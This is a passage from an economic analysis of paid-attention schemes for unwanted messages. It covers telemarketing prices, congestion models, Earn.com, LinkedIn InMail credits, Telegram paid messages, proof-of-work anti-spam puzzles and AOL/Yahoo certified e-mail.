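The last of these would miss many fee-seeking recipients, because someone with a lot of free time can profit from a low price. Ayres and Funk considered using the federal minimum wage, then $5.15 an hour or about nine cents a minute, as a default price. At that rate, a person who leaves the phone beside the television during a ten-minute call earns about 90 cents for almost no effort, and the price would not look suspicious.

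A live caller would notice the silence and hang up. But Ayres and Funk also wanted to let paying telemarketers use recordings, which cost less than staff. With a recording, only a button press would show that somebody was there, and the recipient could press the button without following the pitch.

They point out that television has the same problem. Viewers leave the room during commercials, yet advertisers keep buying them. But television viewers receive programmes rather than cash, so they gain nothing by pretending to be ten people, whereas a household that collects cash on ten phone lines earns ten times as much as it would on one.

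Junk mail is harder still, because the sender isn't present when the recipient opens the envelope or throws it away. Ayres and Funk suggest including a lottery ticket for people who respond.

Goldman (2006), in *A Coasean Analysis of Marketing*, doubts that many people would bother to set prices. They would have to put a value on messages they hadn't seen, including messages about things they did not yet know they wanted. Setting prices by category would help, but it would tempt senders to make their messages fit the cheaper categories. If someone charges $1 for messages about skiing and $100 for everything else, a seller of kitchen knives has a good reason to mention skiing. Marketers may also prefer other media, where they don't have to pay the audience.

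### When more messages arrive than anyone reads

Ayres and Funk, like Kuipers and colleagues, see attention as a shared resource that senders overuse. Anderson and de Palma (2008) model this idea in *Information Congestion*.

They rank all potential senders by what each would earn if the recipient examined its message. Let n be the share of senders who write, and π(n) what the least profitable of them would earn. The recipient can't tell the messages apart, so she picks some at random. If she examines an amount x, measured on the same scale as n, each message has a chance of x/n. Senders join in until the last one only just covers the cost of sending, c:

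(x / n) × π(n) = c.

The recipient stops reading when the effort of examining one more message equals what an average message is worth to her. Congestion occurs when she leaves some messages unread.

Suppose there are 100 senders, and what each would earn if its message were read falls in equal steps from ten cents to nothing. Sending costs one cent, and the recipient reads 20 messages. About 67 senders will write. The one with the least to gain would earn 3.3 cents if its message were read, and the chance of that is 30 percent. Together the senders earn about 133 cents and spend about 67 on sending, so they gain about 67.

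With a tax of seven cents per message, only the 20 most profitable senders write, and the recipient reads everything they send. They earn 180 cents and spend 20 on sending, so the total gain is 160 cents, of which 140 go to whoever collects the tax. The recipient reads 20 messages with or without the tax. If profitable messages also tend to be more useful to her, the tax raises the average quality of her mail and she will read more of it.

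A tax on sending is a mistake when there is no congestion. If sending is so expensive that the recipient reads everything and would like more, senders should get a subsidy. Hermalin and Katz (2004), in *Sender or Receiver*, likewise find that recipients should bear part of the sender's cost under some conditions.

### Paying people to read

The seven-cent tax stops the waste of unread messages, but the recipient still reads too little. She stops at 20 messages because the next would take slightly more effort than it is worth to her, and she ignores the nearly eight cents its sender would gain. Anderson and de Palma show that the best outcome requires both a tax on senders and a subsidy for reading.

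They doubt that the subsidy would work, because the recipient could claim it without reading. Suppose she gets two cents for every message she says she has read, and nobody can check. She will claim the money for every message, read or not, so it won't affect whether she reads the twenty-first. That still depends on the message's value and the effort of reading it. She goes on reading 20 messages and has a higher income.

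This happens even if she likes the messages. A recipient who only wants the fee reads none of them, and an interested one has no reason to read more than she would without the fee. A payment on delivery, like Zmail's e-penny, gives her a reason to accept a message but not to open it.

Advertisers in other media have ways around this. Anderson and de Palma mention that television companies hold viewers' attention with better programmes, and that radio presenters announce prizes for attentive listeners. Pretending to listen is not enough to win, because a listener has to hear the announcement to know how to claim the prize.

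### Why too many people opt out

Some messages, such as phone calls during dinner, are a nuisance even if the recipient ignores them. Anderson and de Palma add this nuisance to the model and let its size differ from person to person.

A simpler example, in which sending and reading cost nothing, helps compare the ways of dealing with it. If a share n of senders writes, the one who benefits least gains 10(1 − n) cents. Each message is worth 1 cent to the recipient before subtracting the nuisance. When access is free, all senders write and gain an average of 5 cents each.

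If the only alternative is to block everything, a recipient opts out when her nuisance cost is above 1. An average message is worth 6 to her and the sender together, so messages are worth sending if the nuisance cost is below 6. Recipients with nuisance costs between 1 and 6 opt out, although senders lose more than those recipients save. Anderson and de Palma therefore conclude that too many people opt out. An opt-out list is still better than a ban on all such messages, because senders and the recipients who don't opt out both gain from them. It is better than unrestricted access only if the nuisance avoided by those who opt out outweighs the lost gains.

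Opting out can also affect the people who stay. Ayres and Funk feared that telemarketers would concentrate on households that had not registered, until these registered too. Goh, Hui and Png found in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* that a 1 percent increase in the first wave of registrations was associated with 3.1 percent more registrations later. HKUST (2017) explains that people who don't opt out may receive more calls when others do. One possible reason is that telemarketers target those who remain because they are more receptive. Later registrations are only indirect evidence of extra calls, and some people may have registered because they heard about the registry from neighbours. Still, the researchers tested the result in several ways, and it agrees with the theory.

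A personal price might slow this process. Telemarketers could pay to reach households that would otherwise have blocked all calls, so they would have less reason to concentrate on the rest.

### Who should set the price?

In this model, a personal price cannot harm people who would otherwise opt out. They can set it so high that nobody writes, and if a sender does pay, both sides gain.

Letting recipients set their own prices can do harm when they would have accepted messages for free. As with attention bonds, each recipient charges a monopoly price, which can make the total gain lower than with free access. At a nuisance cost of 0.5, for example, the total gain falls from 5.5 to 4.1.

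Ayres and Funk knew that households might charge too much, but expected competition among many households to keep prices reasonable. In Anderson and de Palma's model, households don't compete, because each is the only seller of access to its own phone. A company that would earn ten cents from each of two households wants to reach both, so a low price at one gives it no reason to skip the other.

A gatekeeper is also a monopolist, but it chooses a different price. If a share n of senders writes, each pays what the last one earns, so the revenue is

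10n(1 − n).

The gatekeeper cares only about this revenue. It is highest when half of the senders write and each pays 5. The recipient also takes account of what a message costs her, which is her nuisance cost z minus the 1 that the message is worth. Her income is highest when she admits

n = (11 − z) / 20.

The total gain is highest when every sender writes who would earn more than the message costs her. That share is twice as large, up to a maximum of 1:

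n = (11 − z) / 10.

| Nuisance cost per message | Share admitted at the recipient's price | Share admitted at the gatekeeper's price | Share with the highest total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With a nuisance cost of 3, both prices keep out too many senders, but the gatekeeper's price is closer to the best one. The total gain per potential message is 2.75 at the gatekeeper's price, 2.4 at the recipient's price and 3.2 at the best price.

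When the nuisance cost is 9, each message leaves the recipient 8 worse off, after counting what it is worth to her. The gatekeeper still charges 5, which admits many senders who earn less than 8, and the result is a total loss of 0.25. The recipient would charge 9, which is slightly too much, but the result would be a total gain of 0.15.

In this example, the gatekeeper does better when the nuisance cost is between 1 and about 7.7. The personal price does better above that range. It also does better below it, because a recipient who wants the messages lowers her price to get more of them. The gatekeeper's other disadvantage is that it usually charges the same price to reach every recipient. If half of all recipients have a nuisance cost of 3 and half have one of 9, personal prices do slightly better, with an average gain of 1.275 compared with 1.25.

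It is hard to say which range most people are in. Anderson and de Palma cite a finding that most consumers were unwilling to pay even small fees to join the state lists that came before the national registry. Florida, for example, charged $10 for the first year, or about 1.4 cents per call avoided for someone who received two sales calls a day. But many people had never heard of the state lists, and the national registry became very popular, which suggests that many people were better off without the calls.

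### What happens if recipients can leave, or pretend

The gatekeeper's advantage at a nuisance cost of 3 comes at the recipient's expense. She loses 1 per potential message, while the gatekeeper takes in 2.5 and the senders gain 1.25. She would leave if she could, but the model assumes that she won't disconnect her phone or close her e-mail account just to escape advertising.

The gatekeeper could keep her by giving her something worth more than 1, such as free e-mail storage. Anderson and de Palma note that if enough e-mail providers competed for her in this way, the result would be the same as with a personal price, except that she would receive gifts instead of money. Gifts may discourage fee-seeking recipients better than money would, because someone with 1,000 accounts can spend 1,000 small payments but has little use for 1,000 times the storage.

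In Anderson and de Palma's model, recipients differ only in their nuisance cost, and all of them value the messages. As with attention bonds, adding fee-seeking recipients lowers the price that senders will pay. If half of the recipients asking for a given price are fee-seekers, a genuine recipient with a nuisance cost of 3 has to lower her price from 6 to 3.5, and her gain falls from 1.6 to 0.45. If fewer than one in five are genuine, senders won't pay enough to cover her costs.

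The problem is worse for people with a high nuisance cost, who most need a personal price. At a cost of 9, senders will pay enough only if more than 80 percent of the people who ask for that price are genuine. Otherwise the recipient will get no messages, which is still better than the gatekeeper's half. But a gatekeeper that keeps the money does not attract recipients who are seeking fees.

### Profitable messages and useful ones

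Anderson and de Palma expect messages that are profitable for senders to be usually useful to recipients too, in which case a higher price improves the mail. They point to the January 2006 increase in American postal rates, when the lowest bulk rate rose from 8.8 to 13.1 cents and the first-class rate only from 37 to 39 cents. Recipients who know that only the better offers are worth posting might open more of them, so companies might even be willing to pay more for postage.

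But the more profitable message can also be the less useful one. Suppose a credit card offer earns its sender eight cents if the recipient reads it and is worth one cent to her, while a local theatre's programme earns five cents and is worth six. The programme is worth more to sender and recipient together, 11 cents compared with nine. If sending costs one cent and there are plenty of card companies, they will keep writing until she reads only one message in eight and they break even. The theatre could then expect to earn only 0.6 cents per message, less than the cost of sending, so it sends nothing and her mailbox fills with card offers. Anderson and de Palma call this Gresham's law of junk mail, after the rule that bad money drives out good. If reading a card offer takes more than one cent's worth of effort, she stops reading altogether, and the companies and the theatre have no reason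 to write.

A fee does not help the theatre, because if the recipient charges six cents, a card company can pay it and the theatre can't. Ayres and Nalebuff would let her set a lower price for theatres, but then card companies would have a reason to describe their offers as theatre news, as Goldman warns.

A higher price can even end all communication. In another of Anderson and de Palma's examples, only the less profitable half of the messages is useful to the recipient. She reads her mail in the hope of finding these messages, but a higher sending cost removes them first. She then reads less, which drives out more senders. If the most profitable message would earn ten cents, she gets no mail once the sending cost exceeds 1.25 cents.

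## Earn.com, LinkedIn and Telegram: three rules for when a stranger's message costs money

Boxbe's members were paid for acknowledging a stranger's message. Earn.com, which was offering a similar paid inbox by 2017, charged the sender only if the recipient replied. LinkedIn once had much the same rule for messages to strangers but reversed it in 2015, so a sender now loses a credit when nobody answers. Telegram lets recipients charge for every message, whether or not they answer.

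### A price for a reply

Earn.com began in 2013 as 21 Inc., a maker of chips and hardware for bitcoin mining, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase acquires paid inbox startup Earn.com for $100M+* (2018). Members of its paid inbox created a public profile and set a price for contacting them. The recruiting news site ERE reported a maximum price of $100, and MediaPost saw examples of around $20 on the company's website. Members were paid in bitcoin, which they could keep or give to charity.

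Few people can get strangers to pay $20 to hear from them, so in May 2017 the company added lists of members who shared a profession, a skill or a social network. A business could write to everyone on a list at once. "You need not be famous," its chief executive, Balaji Srinivasan, says in Coinspeaker's *Bitcoin Startup 21 Inc Officially Launches ‘Lists’ to Let Users Earn Money*. Each list's manager set the price per reply. According to Brave New Coin's *21 launches Lists, for bitcoin powered ‘microconsulting’*, the list for JavaScript programmers required professional knowledge of the language, while the bitcoin list required little or no qualification.

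The company's announcement *21.co is now Earn.com* advises members to join lists to get more paid messages, which is what a fee-seeking recipient would do anyway. It reports that more than 30 percent of recipients replied within 24 hours when offered $1, and more than 70 percent when offered $10. It compares these rates with 1.7 percent for ordinary e-mail to strangers.

That comparison flatters Earn.com, because everyone on it had agreed to receive paid messages. Recruiterflow's *LinkedIn InMail for Recruiters* puts the response rate for recruiters' messages on LinkedIn at 18 to 25 percent in 2026, even though LinkedIn doesn't pay recipients. The audiences and years differ, but the first dollar may have bought fewer extra replies than Earn.com's figures suggest. Raising the offer was also expensive. At the lowest rates Earn.com reported, 1,000 messages would bring 300 replies for $300 or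 700 replies for $7,000, so each of the extra 400 replies would cost $16.75.

### Paying only for replies

If a sender pays f for each reply, a reply is worth m to him on average, and the chance of getting one is p, his expected gain per message is

p × (m − f).

This is positive whenever a reply is worth more than it costs, however small p is. A sender who expects one reply per 1,000 messages has a reason to write, as does one who expects 500. The fee makes senders consider what a reply is worth, but not how many people they will bother to get one.

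Suppose a company sends an offer to 10,000 members and pays $1 for each reply. Twenty members are interested, and each of their replies is worth $30 to the company. If only those 20 reply, the company gains $580, and the other 9,980 have wasted time on the message. If 3,000 uninterested members also reply to collect their dollar, the company loses $2,420. So when senders pay per reply, junk mail becomes expensive only if people who don't want it reply anyway.

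But such replies also cost careful senders money. As with the newsletter, the sender breaks even only if at least f / v of the replies come from interested people. If a reply from an interested person is worth $30 to him, he needs one in every 30 replies to be genuine when the fee is $1, and two in every three when it is $20. The sender still does better than under Zmail's rule, where he also pays for subscribers who never answer.

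### The reply that means nothing

Requiring a reply makes the fee a little harder to claim. A recipient who pastes in "Thanks, but this isn't for me" spends perhaps five seconds, which is worth 2.5 cents at $18 an hour. If the fee is $1 per reply, she earns 40 times that. Scoring replies for quality could reduce the temptation to do this, but a polite refusal can be an honest answer, and the sender can't tell whether she considered his offer before refusing it.

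Earn.com made it somewhat difficult to open extra accounts. HackerNoon, a technology site, says new members needed a company or school e-mail address. That would stop most people from opening hundreds of accounts, though someone who owned a web domain could perhaps have created many plausible company addresses. It would not stop one real person from sending hundreds of insincere replies. ERE also found that the site paid new members a total of 85 cents for completing the sign-up steps.

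Members could attract more messages by exaggerating their interests. *Search for users and pay them to reply with the new search*, another post by the company, invites market researchers to look for people interested in subjects such as snowboarding, travel and food. Someone who had never snowboarded could gain by claiming an interest in it, like the anglers who pose as gardeners.

The rule also underpays honest recipients, because judging a message takes most of the time but they are paid only if they reply. Suppose a member spends a minute, worth 30 cents to her, reading each of ten messages, and answers only the one that interests her. She earns $1 for $3 worth of her time. If she also pastes a refusal in reply to each of the other nine, she earns $10.

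MediaPost objected that, by the conventional wisdom of direct marketing, a person who must be paid to respond is not a very good long-term prospect. It also asked whether a response meant a query or a purchase. These objections matter less for surveys, where the sender wants an answer rather than a sale, but a bored recipient can still fill in a survey at random.

### Whether to answer a message that comes with money

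Members of an online community discussed whether to adopt Earn.com alongside their ordinary inboxes. The person who proposed it had in mind junior researchers with a promising paper and no connections. Senior researchers get so many requests for comments, most of them not worth the time, that they may never discover the good paper. The junior researcher may not send it because they expect it to be overlooked. An offer of money could show that the sender thinks the message is important, and would compensate the recipient for finding out whether it is. It could also replace labels such as "urgent", which reward people who exaggerate.

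One objection was that people with bad ideas might be even more willing to pay than people with good ones, and that a few dollars means little to someone rich. The proposer conceded that "costly signal" was not quite the right term, because the money goes to the recipient instead of being destroyed, and can compensate them even if it reveals nothing about the sender.

Payment on reply weakens the signal further. Someone who sends the senior researcher a bad paper pays nothing if she ignores it. Anyone who values a reply at more than the price has reason to ask for one. The recipient also sets one price for all strangers, so she can't tell from the amount which message is more urgent.

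Some participants thought a payment would make a message look less important, because a sender who believed the recipient would want to read it would not need to pay her. Similarly, in the office experiment, workers were slower to open messages with a little currency attached than messages with none. Participants suggested personal introductions instead, since a mutual acquaintance can comment on the quality of the work. The proposer replied that introductions require knowing the right people, and that paying $50 might be easier than networking to meet them.

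Another participant lacked the time and energy to answer messages. The proposer suggested that money could partly make up for this. The participant thought it would take at least 20 euros, but worried that people who didn't want to spend that much would stop writing. Others had no trouble with their e-mail, or were bothered mainly by marketing and mailing lists, so they had little to gain from charging other members of the community.

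### What Coinbase did with the paid inbox

Crowdfund Insider's *Coinbase Reportedly Plans to Shut Down Cryptocurrency Learning Platform Earn.com* repeats the company's claim that thousands of senders had sent paid messages worth millions of dollars. This shows some businesses were willing to pay, but not how many replies were useful or how many senders came back.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Earn.com in April 2018. SiliconANGLE cites two reports of the price, one of slightly more than $100 million and another of more than $120 million. Srinivasan became Coinbase's chief technology officer, and Fortune (2018) reported plans to expand Earn.com beyond paid e-mail. But according to Fortune's *Balaji Srinivasan*, many observers called the deal an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff.

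About eighteen months later, Coinbase told customers that it was closing Earn.com to concentrate on Coinbase Earn, which pays people in cryptocurrency for completing lessons about it. The Block's *Coinbase to begin 'sunsetting Earn.com'; will focus on Coinbase Earn product* reports that customers had until 20 February 2020 to withdraw their balances. The closure is weak evidence against paid replies, because if Coinbase mainly wanted Srinivasan and the staff, it might have dropped even a paid inbox that worked well.

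### LinkedIn reverses its refund

LinkedIn's paying customers get a monthly allowance of credits for InMail, which lets them message people they are not connected to. In early 2014, Entelo's *What LinkedIn InMail Changes Mean for You* described these messages as "response guaranteed". If the recipient didn't answer within seven days, LinkedIn returned the credit. As on Earn.com, the sender paid only for replies, but LinkedIn kept the money.

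A guarantee like this seems fair to the sender, but it also encouraged bulk mailing. OpenView's *LinkedIn's New InMail Policy* (2015) says some customers sent generic messages in bulk because they expected no penalty for unanswered ones.

LinkedIn reversed the rule on 15 January 2015. Recruiter's *LinkedIn InMail changes lead to mixed feelings in recruitment industry* (2015) reports that senders would now get a credit back only if the recipient answered within 90 days, even if the answer was "not interested". At the same time, LinkedIn raised the monthly allowance for the larger recruiters' accounts from 50 credits to 100 or 150. Withdrawing an unanswered message did not earn the credit back, according to RecruitingBlogs' *LinkedIn Updates its InMail Credits and Renewals*.

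LinkedIn still returns the InMail credit for every message that the recipient accepts, declines or answers within 90 days, according to its *InMail message credits and renewal process*. A Quick Reply, which is a ready-made response, counts as an answer.

With A new credits a month and a response rate of p, a sender who uses every returned credit can eventually send an average of

A / p

messages a month under the old rule, and

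A / (1 − p)

under the new one. At a response rate of 20 percent, 50 credits were enough for 250 messages under the old rule. Under the new rule, 100 credits are enough for only 125. Under the old rule, a sender whose response rate fell to 10 percent could send 500.

Boolean Black Belt's *How to Get Unlimited LinkedIn InMails* gives totals of 244 and 125 messages for similar examples. For a sender with 100 credits and an 80 percent response rate, it gives 295 messages under the new rule, but this counts only the original credits and the first three rounds of returned credits. If the sender keeps using returned credits, the total approaches 500, although replies take time to arrive.

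The new rule also changes which people are worth writing to. Suppose a credit is worth $1 to a recruiter and an average reply is worth $5. He has two lists of people, one with a 40 percent reply rate and the other with a 2 percent reply rate. Under the old rule, he gained an average of $1.60 per message on the first list and eight cents on the second, so he wrote to both. Now he gains $1.40 per message on the first list and loses 88 cents on the second. Writing to someone is now profitable only if the chance of a reply is above one in six.

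Boolean Strings' *Work Around New LinkedIn InMail Policy in 2015* objected that silence does not prove a message was spam, since people are busy and often don't answer when they aren't interested. That is true, so good recruiters lose some credits unfairly. But a message that doesn't interest the recipient still takes some of her time, and the old rule gave the sender no reason to consider that. Rob Harper, a training manager at a recruitment firm, told *Recruiter* that the change would push senders with low response rates to improve their messages.

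LinkedIn had earlier stopped recruiters from sending free InMails to certain members of the recruiters' own groups, and said response rates then rose 25 percent overall, ERE reports. Losing a free channel may have made recruiters more selective, or the restriction may have removed messages that people seldom answered. LinkedIn also decided to warn recruiters whose response rate fell below 13 percent on 100 or more InMails in 14 days. TestGorilla, which sells tests for job applicants, says the threshold still applied in 2026.

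### Why nobody feigns interest on LinkedIn

LinkedIn doesn't pay members to accept messages, so they have no financial reason to open extra accounts or pretend to be looking for a job. Recruiters can still get useless replies, but a member who answers probably wants the job, is curious or is being polite.

However, when she politely declines an irrelevant message, the sender now gets a credit back and can use it to bother somebody else. Under the old rule, he lost the credit if she declined. A member can now discourage him by ignoring the message, which also prevents him from sending her another InMail, but LinkedIn sends her an automatic reminder within three days.

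Senders can exploit this by asking for a refusal. Writing "If this isn't for you, just press decline" is considerate, but a recipient who does so also returns the sender's credit. A recruiter whose pitch interests one person in 100 but persuades 60 others to decline can send about two and a half times his monthly allowance. But he still has to find somebody to hire, and Roddy Donaldson, who runs a recruitment company, told Recruiter that after a "not interested" response "you're no further forward with the prospective candidate".

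LinkedIn can profit from messages that nobody answers, because customers who run out of credits may buy more or upgrade their accounts. But it also needs members to keep opening their mail, or recruiters will have no reason to subscribe.

### Telegram charges before the recipient has read anything

Telegram introduced paid messages on 7 March 2025. Telegram's *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More* explains that subscribers to its Premium service can charge people outside their contacts for writing to them. Senders pay in Stars, Telegram's virtual currency. Recipients can exempt particular people, or all members of particular groups, from the fee. Group owners can also charge for messages in their groups.

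Telegram lets each recipient set her own price, up to a maximum. According to Telegram's technical documentation, the sender pays for every message, not just the first. If the price has risen above the amount he authorised, his message doesn't go through, so the recipient can't charge him more without his knowledge. Telegram takes a commission. ChainCatcher's *Telegram 11.8 version update* puts the recipient's share at 85 percent, so a message that costs 100 Stars earns her 85.

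She can return the Stars with one tap. When she exempts someone from future charges, she can also refund everything that person has paid her. This works like an attention bond, except that she keeps the money if she does nothing.

Telegram's rule deters senders more than LinkedIn's, because the sender pays even for messages that get an answer. If the recruiter in the earlier example has to pay $1 for every message, his gain per message on the good list falls from $1.40 to $1, and his loss on the bad list rises from 88 cents to 90. Unlike on LinkedIn, the recipient gets most of the fee, without having to read or answer anything.

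Telegram's rule is harder to exploit than Earn.com's lists, because a recipient who wants fees has to find people who want to write to her. She also needs a Premium subscription. If that costs $5 a month and she charges $1 per message, she needs six paid messages a month to come out ahead.

A recipient could attract paid messages by advertising something that people want. A fake landlord could offer a cheap flat and set a price of $1 per message. If he asks an applicant five questions, one at a time, he earns $4.25 from the five answers. With 100 applicants he makes $425, without ever asking for a deposit. John Levine predicted this kind of fraud for attention bonds.

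In the same update, Telegram introduced a page of information about unknown senders, such as their country, when they joined and when they last changed their name or picture. This protects recipients, but not the applicant, who writes first. Recipients also have to wait 21 days before they can withdraw Stars they have earned. Telegram attributes the delay to "operational reasons", but it could also give applicants time to complain. That would help them only if the company then cancelled the payments.

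It is unclear how many people charge for messages on Telegram, how much they earn, or whether anyone has tried the landlord's trick. The headlines of Telegram's updates from January to March 2026 mention no change to paid messages.

| Service | Who pays | What costs the sender money or a credit | Who gets the money | Cheapest way for a recipient to abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn.com | Sender | A reply | Recipient | Join many lists and paste in the same polite reply |
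| LinkedIn, until January 2015 | Sender, through a subscription | A reply | LinkedIn | Answer only to use up the sender's credit; she earns nothing |
| LinkedIn, since January 2015 | Sender, through a subscription | No response within 90 days | LinkedIn | Ignore a welcome message; she earns nothing |
| Telegram | Sender | Every message | Recipient, after Telegram's commission | Attract strangers with a false offer and ignore them or prolong the conversation |

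### Does taking the money create a duty to read?

In the discussion about Earn.com, one participant said that the worst thing about e-mail was feeling obliged to answer it, and that a message that had cost the sender $5 would make this worse because deleting it would seem heartless. The participant would also hesitate to send a paid message, because it would pressure the recipient. The fee might therefore discourage considerate senders but not people who don't care about others' feelings.

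The participant had assumed that the sender paid even if nobody answered. When others pointed out that Earn.com charged only for replies, the participant agreed that this answered the objection but raised another. Even a short "sorry, I can't help" would now cost the sender money, so a considerate recipient might prefer not to reply, leaving the sender unsure whether the message had been read. A less considerate recipient would send the same refusal and collect the fee.

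Someone else wanted a button that would tell the sender she had read the message and was not interested, perhaps for a smaller charge. LinkedIn's decline button does roughly this, though since 2015 a decline has cost the sender nothing. Recipients who feel guilty about ignoring a recruiter can click it to relieve their guilt.

On Telegram, the original objection applies in full, because the recipient is paid before she reads the message. A stranger who pays $5 to ask a question probably expects her at least to read it, and she may feel that she owes him an answer, though she could reasonably say that she sold only the right to message her, not a promise to read. She can refund the $5, but she has to open the conversation to do so.

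## Fees the recipient does not keep: computation, certified mail and charity stamps

The most direct way to stop people from accepting messages for the money is to send the money to someone else, or to make the sender spend something that nobody can collect, such as computing time. The cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested the second approach, in which the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle before sending each message.

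### Ten seconds of work per message

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposes that the sender do a calculation for each message that might take ten seconds to do and a hundredth of a second to check. At ten seconds each, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day, but someone writing to five friends would hardly notice the delay.

The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient's address and the time, so a sender can't use one answer for two recipients. Solving 1,000 puzzles must also take about 1,000 times as long as solving one. In one example, based on square roots, the sender has to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a given prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 36 is 23 plus 13. With a prime of about 300 digits, finding an answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications,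 and checking it takes one.

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes the best-known version, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number, always the same number for the same text.

1. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date and a random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the line. If the hash doesn't start with enough zeros, it changes the random number and tries again.
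3. When it succeeds, it attaches the line to the message.
4. The recipient's computer calculates the hash once. It also checks the address and the date, and that it hasn't received the same line before.

If the hash is written in base 16, each extra zero multiplies the expected number of attempts by 16. Five zeros take about a million attempts.

A solved puzzle is worthless to the recipient, so a criminal with hijacked computers can't turn solved puzzles into cash, as he could with Zmail's e-pennies. But he can still make those computers solve puzzles for his own mail.

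Dwork and Naor did leave one way for recipients to earn money. Puzzles would make it impossible to announce a conference to thousands of people, so a central authority would know a shortcut and charge bulk senders to use it. Because the charge was meant only as a deterrent, they thought the authority could pass the money on to recipients after covering its costs. They expected people who wanted a mailing to put its sender on a list of frequent correspondents, who would not have to solve puzzles or pay. But a subscriber who wanted the money would leave the sender off her list.

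### How hard the puzzle has to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long a puzzle must take to stop spam, in two ways.

The first assumes that spammers buy their own computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day to run, and a spammer with 100 of them would want another $1 a day from each as wages. Spammers were then charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the higher price could return. With one sale per 33,000 messages, an advertiser can afford 0.1 cents per message if each sale brings in $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a computer has to send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2, so the puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to deter spammers.

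The second calculation assumes that spammers use a million hijacked computers. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate messages a day. To keep spam to 1 percent of that number, each hijacked computer can send no more than 250 messages a day, so the puzzle must take almost six minutes.

Even six minutes seems bearable for the average computer, which sent only about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, but some people send far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

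| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Messages per spamming computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Customers who send too much in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who send too much in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The percentages in the first column allow for customers whose computers are four times slower than a spammer's. The hourly figures are worse because spammers' computers run all day, while many customers turn theirs on shortly before writing a message.

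A fee in money would be much easier on these customers. If a computer costs $1 a day, about six minutes of its time is worth only 0.4 cents. Somebody who writes 300 messages a day could pay $1.20 and send them all at once, but one computer would need almost 29 hours to solve the 300 puzzles. A spammer who hijacks other people's computers pays nothing for their time, and the owners may not notice, because the computers can solve puzzles when idle.

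### Different puzzles for different senders

Back objected that senders should have to solve puzzles only when they first contact someone. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculation but would add a lot of complications. Exempting later messages would help ordinary users. If one message in 20 goes to a stranger, a limit of 250 puzzles a day allows 5,000 messages a day. A shop that writes to many new customers would gain much less.

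In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu suggests giving an easy puzzle to senders with a good record and a hard one to new senders and recent spammers. Opening a new account doesn't help a spammer, because every new account starts with the hard puzzle. Liu simulated this with a filter that caught 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate mail. Spammers had to compute for an average of 349 seconds per message, and legitimate senders for 52. At 52 seconds per message, a sender can still send about 1,660 messages a day. The average for legitimate senders is high partly because a false alarm also makes the puzzles harder for the sender's next few messages.

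A criminal could hijack a computer with a good record and solve only the easy puzzle until somebody noticed, which Liu assumes would take minutes. John Levine reports on CircleID that Dwork had agreed a couple of years earlier that hijacked computers made puzzles unusable, but Dwork was judging the original scheme.

*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2018) describes a scheme in which the work required depends on the message. If a spam filter flags a message as suspicious, the sender's computer has to spend an hour solving a puzzle; otherwise the message goes straight through. With a filter that is right 99.9 percent of the time, legitimate messages take 3.6 seconds of work on average, while a spammer's computer can solve only 24 puzzles a day. Gardner-Stephen concludes that ten million hijacked computers could send just 24 million messages a day,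 but the correct figure is 240 million.

A spammer can also avoid solving puzzles by sending a huge number of messages and giving up on those the filter stops. By Laurie and Clayton's estimate, each of a million hijacked computers would have to send 47,000 messages a day to keep spam at its 2004 level. The filter would miss about 47 of these, nearly twice as many as the computer could deliver by solving puzzles. Gardner-Stephen would temporarily block computers that repeatedly leave puzzles unsolved, but a spammer can spread his attempts over many mail servers.

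So the puzzle does little about the spam that a filter misses. It is more useful to a legitimate sender whose message looks like spam, because an hour of computing is better than losing the message. Recipients can then use a stricter filter without losing as much legitimate mail.

### Paying AOL and Yahoo

In February 2006, AOL and Yahoo announced that companies could pay between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message to get past their spam filters. Goodmail would collect the fee and pass most of it on to AOL and Yahoo, according to the International Herald Tribune's *campaign against 'premium' e-mail* (2006). The Associated Press' *Yahoo, AOL to charge some e-mail senders* (2006) reports that senders had to promise to write only to people who had agreed to hear from them. In return, their messages would stay out of the spam folder and keep their pictures and links. Seltzer's *Goodmail,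 One Year Later* (2007) adds that senders had to meet Goodmail's standards before they could pay.

Campaigners called AOL's certified e-mail plan an "e-mail tax". eWeek's *Opposition Grows Against AOLs E-Mail Plan* lists the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the Humane Society, the Democratic National Committee and Gun Owners of America among the opponents. AOL accused them of spreading misinformation and called the system a "timely and necessary safety and security measure", according to BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006).

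The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *debate rages over plan to let charities messages bypass spam filters* (2006) reports that charities would pay nothing in 2006 and 0.04 cents per message from 2007. A mailing to 500,000 people would then cost a charity $200 and a business at least $1,250.

Even with a discount, the objection remained that AOL and Yahoo would profit from bad filters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that certification is valuable only if it keeps a sender's mail out of the spam filter. EFF (2006) argued that this gave AOL and Yahoo a reason to treat more mail as spam.

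Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Let v be what a message is worth to the sender if it reaches the inbox, and d the chance that it gets there without payment. If certification guarantees delivery, it is worth buying when

(1 − d) × v > f.

Suppose v is five cents. If 98 percent of the sender's messages arrive without certification, certifying them is worth 0.1 cents per message, so he won't pay a quarter of a cent for it. If the provider's filter starts losing one message in ten, certification is worth half a cent per message, so he will pay.

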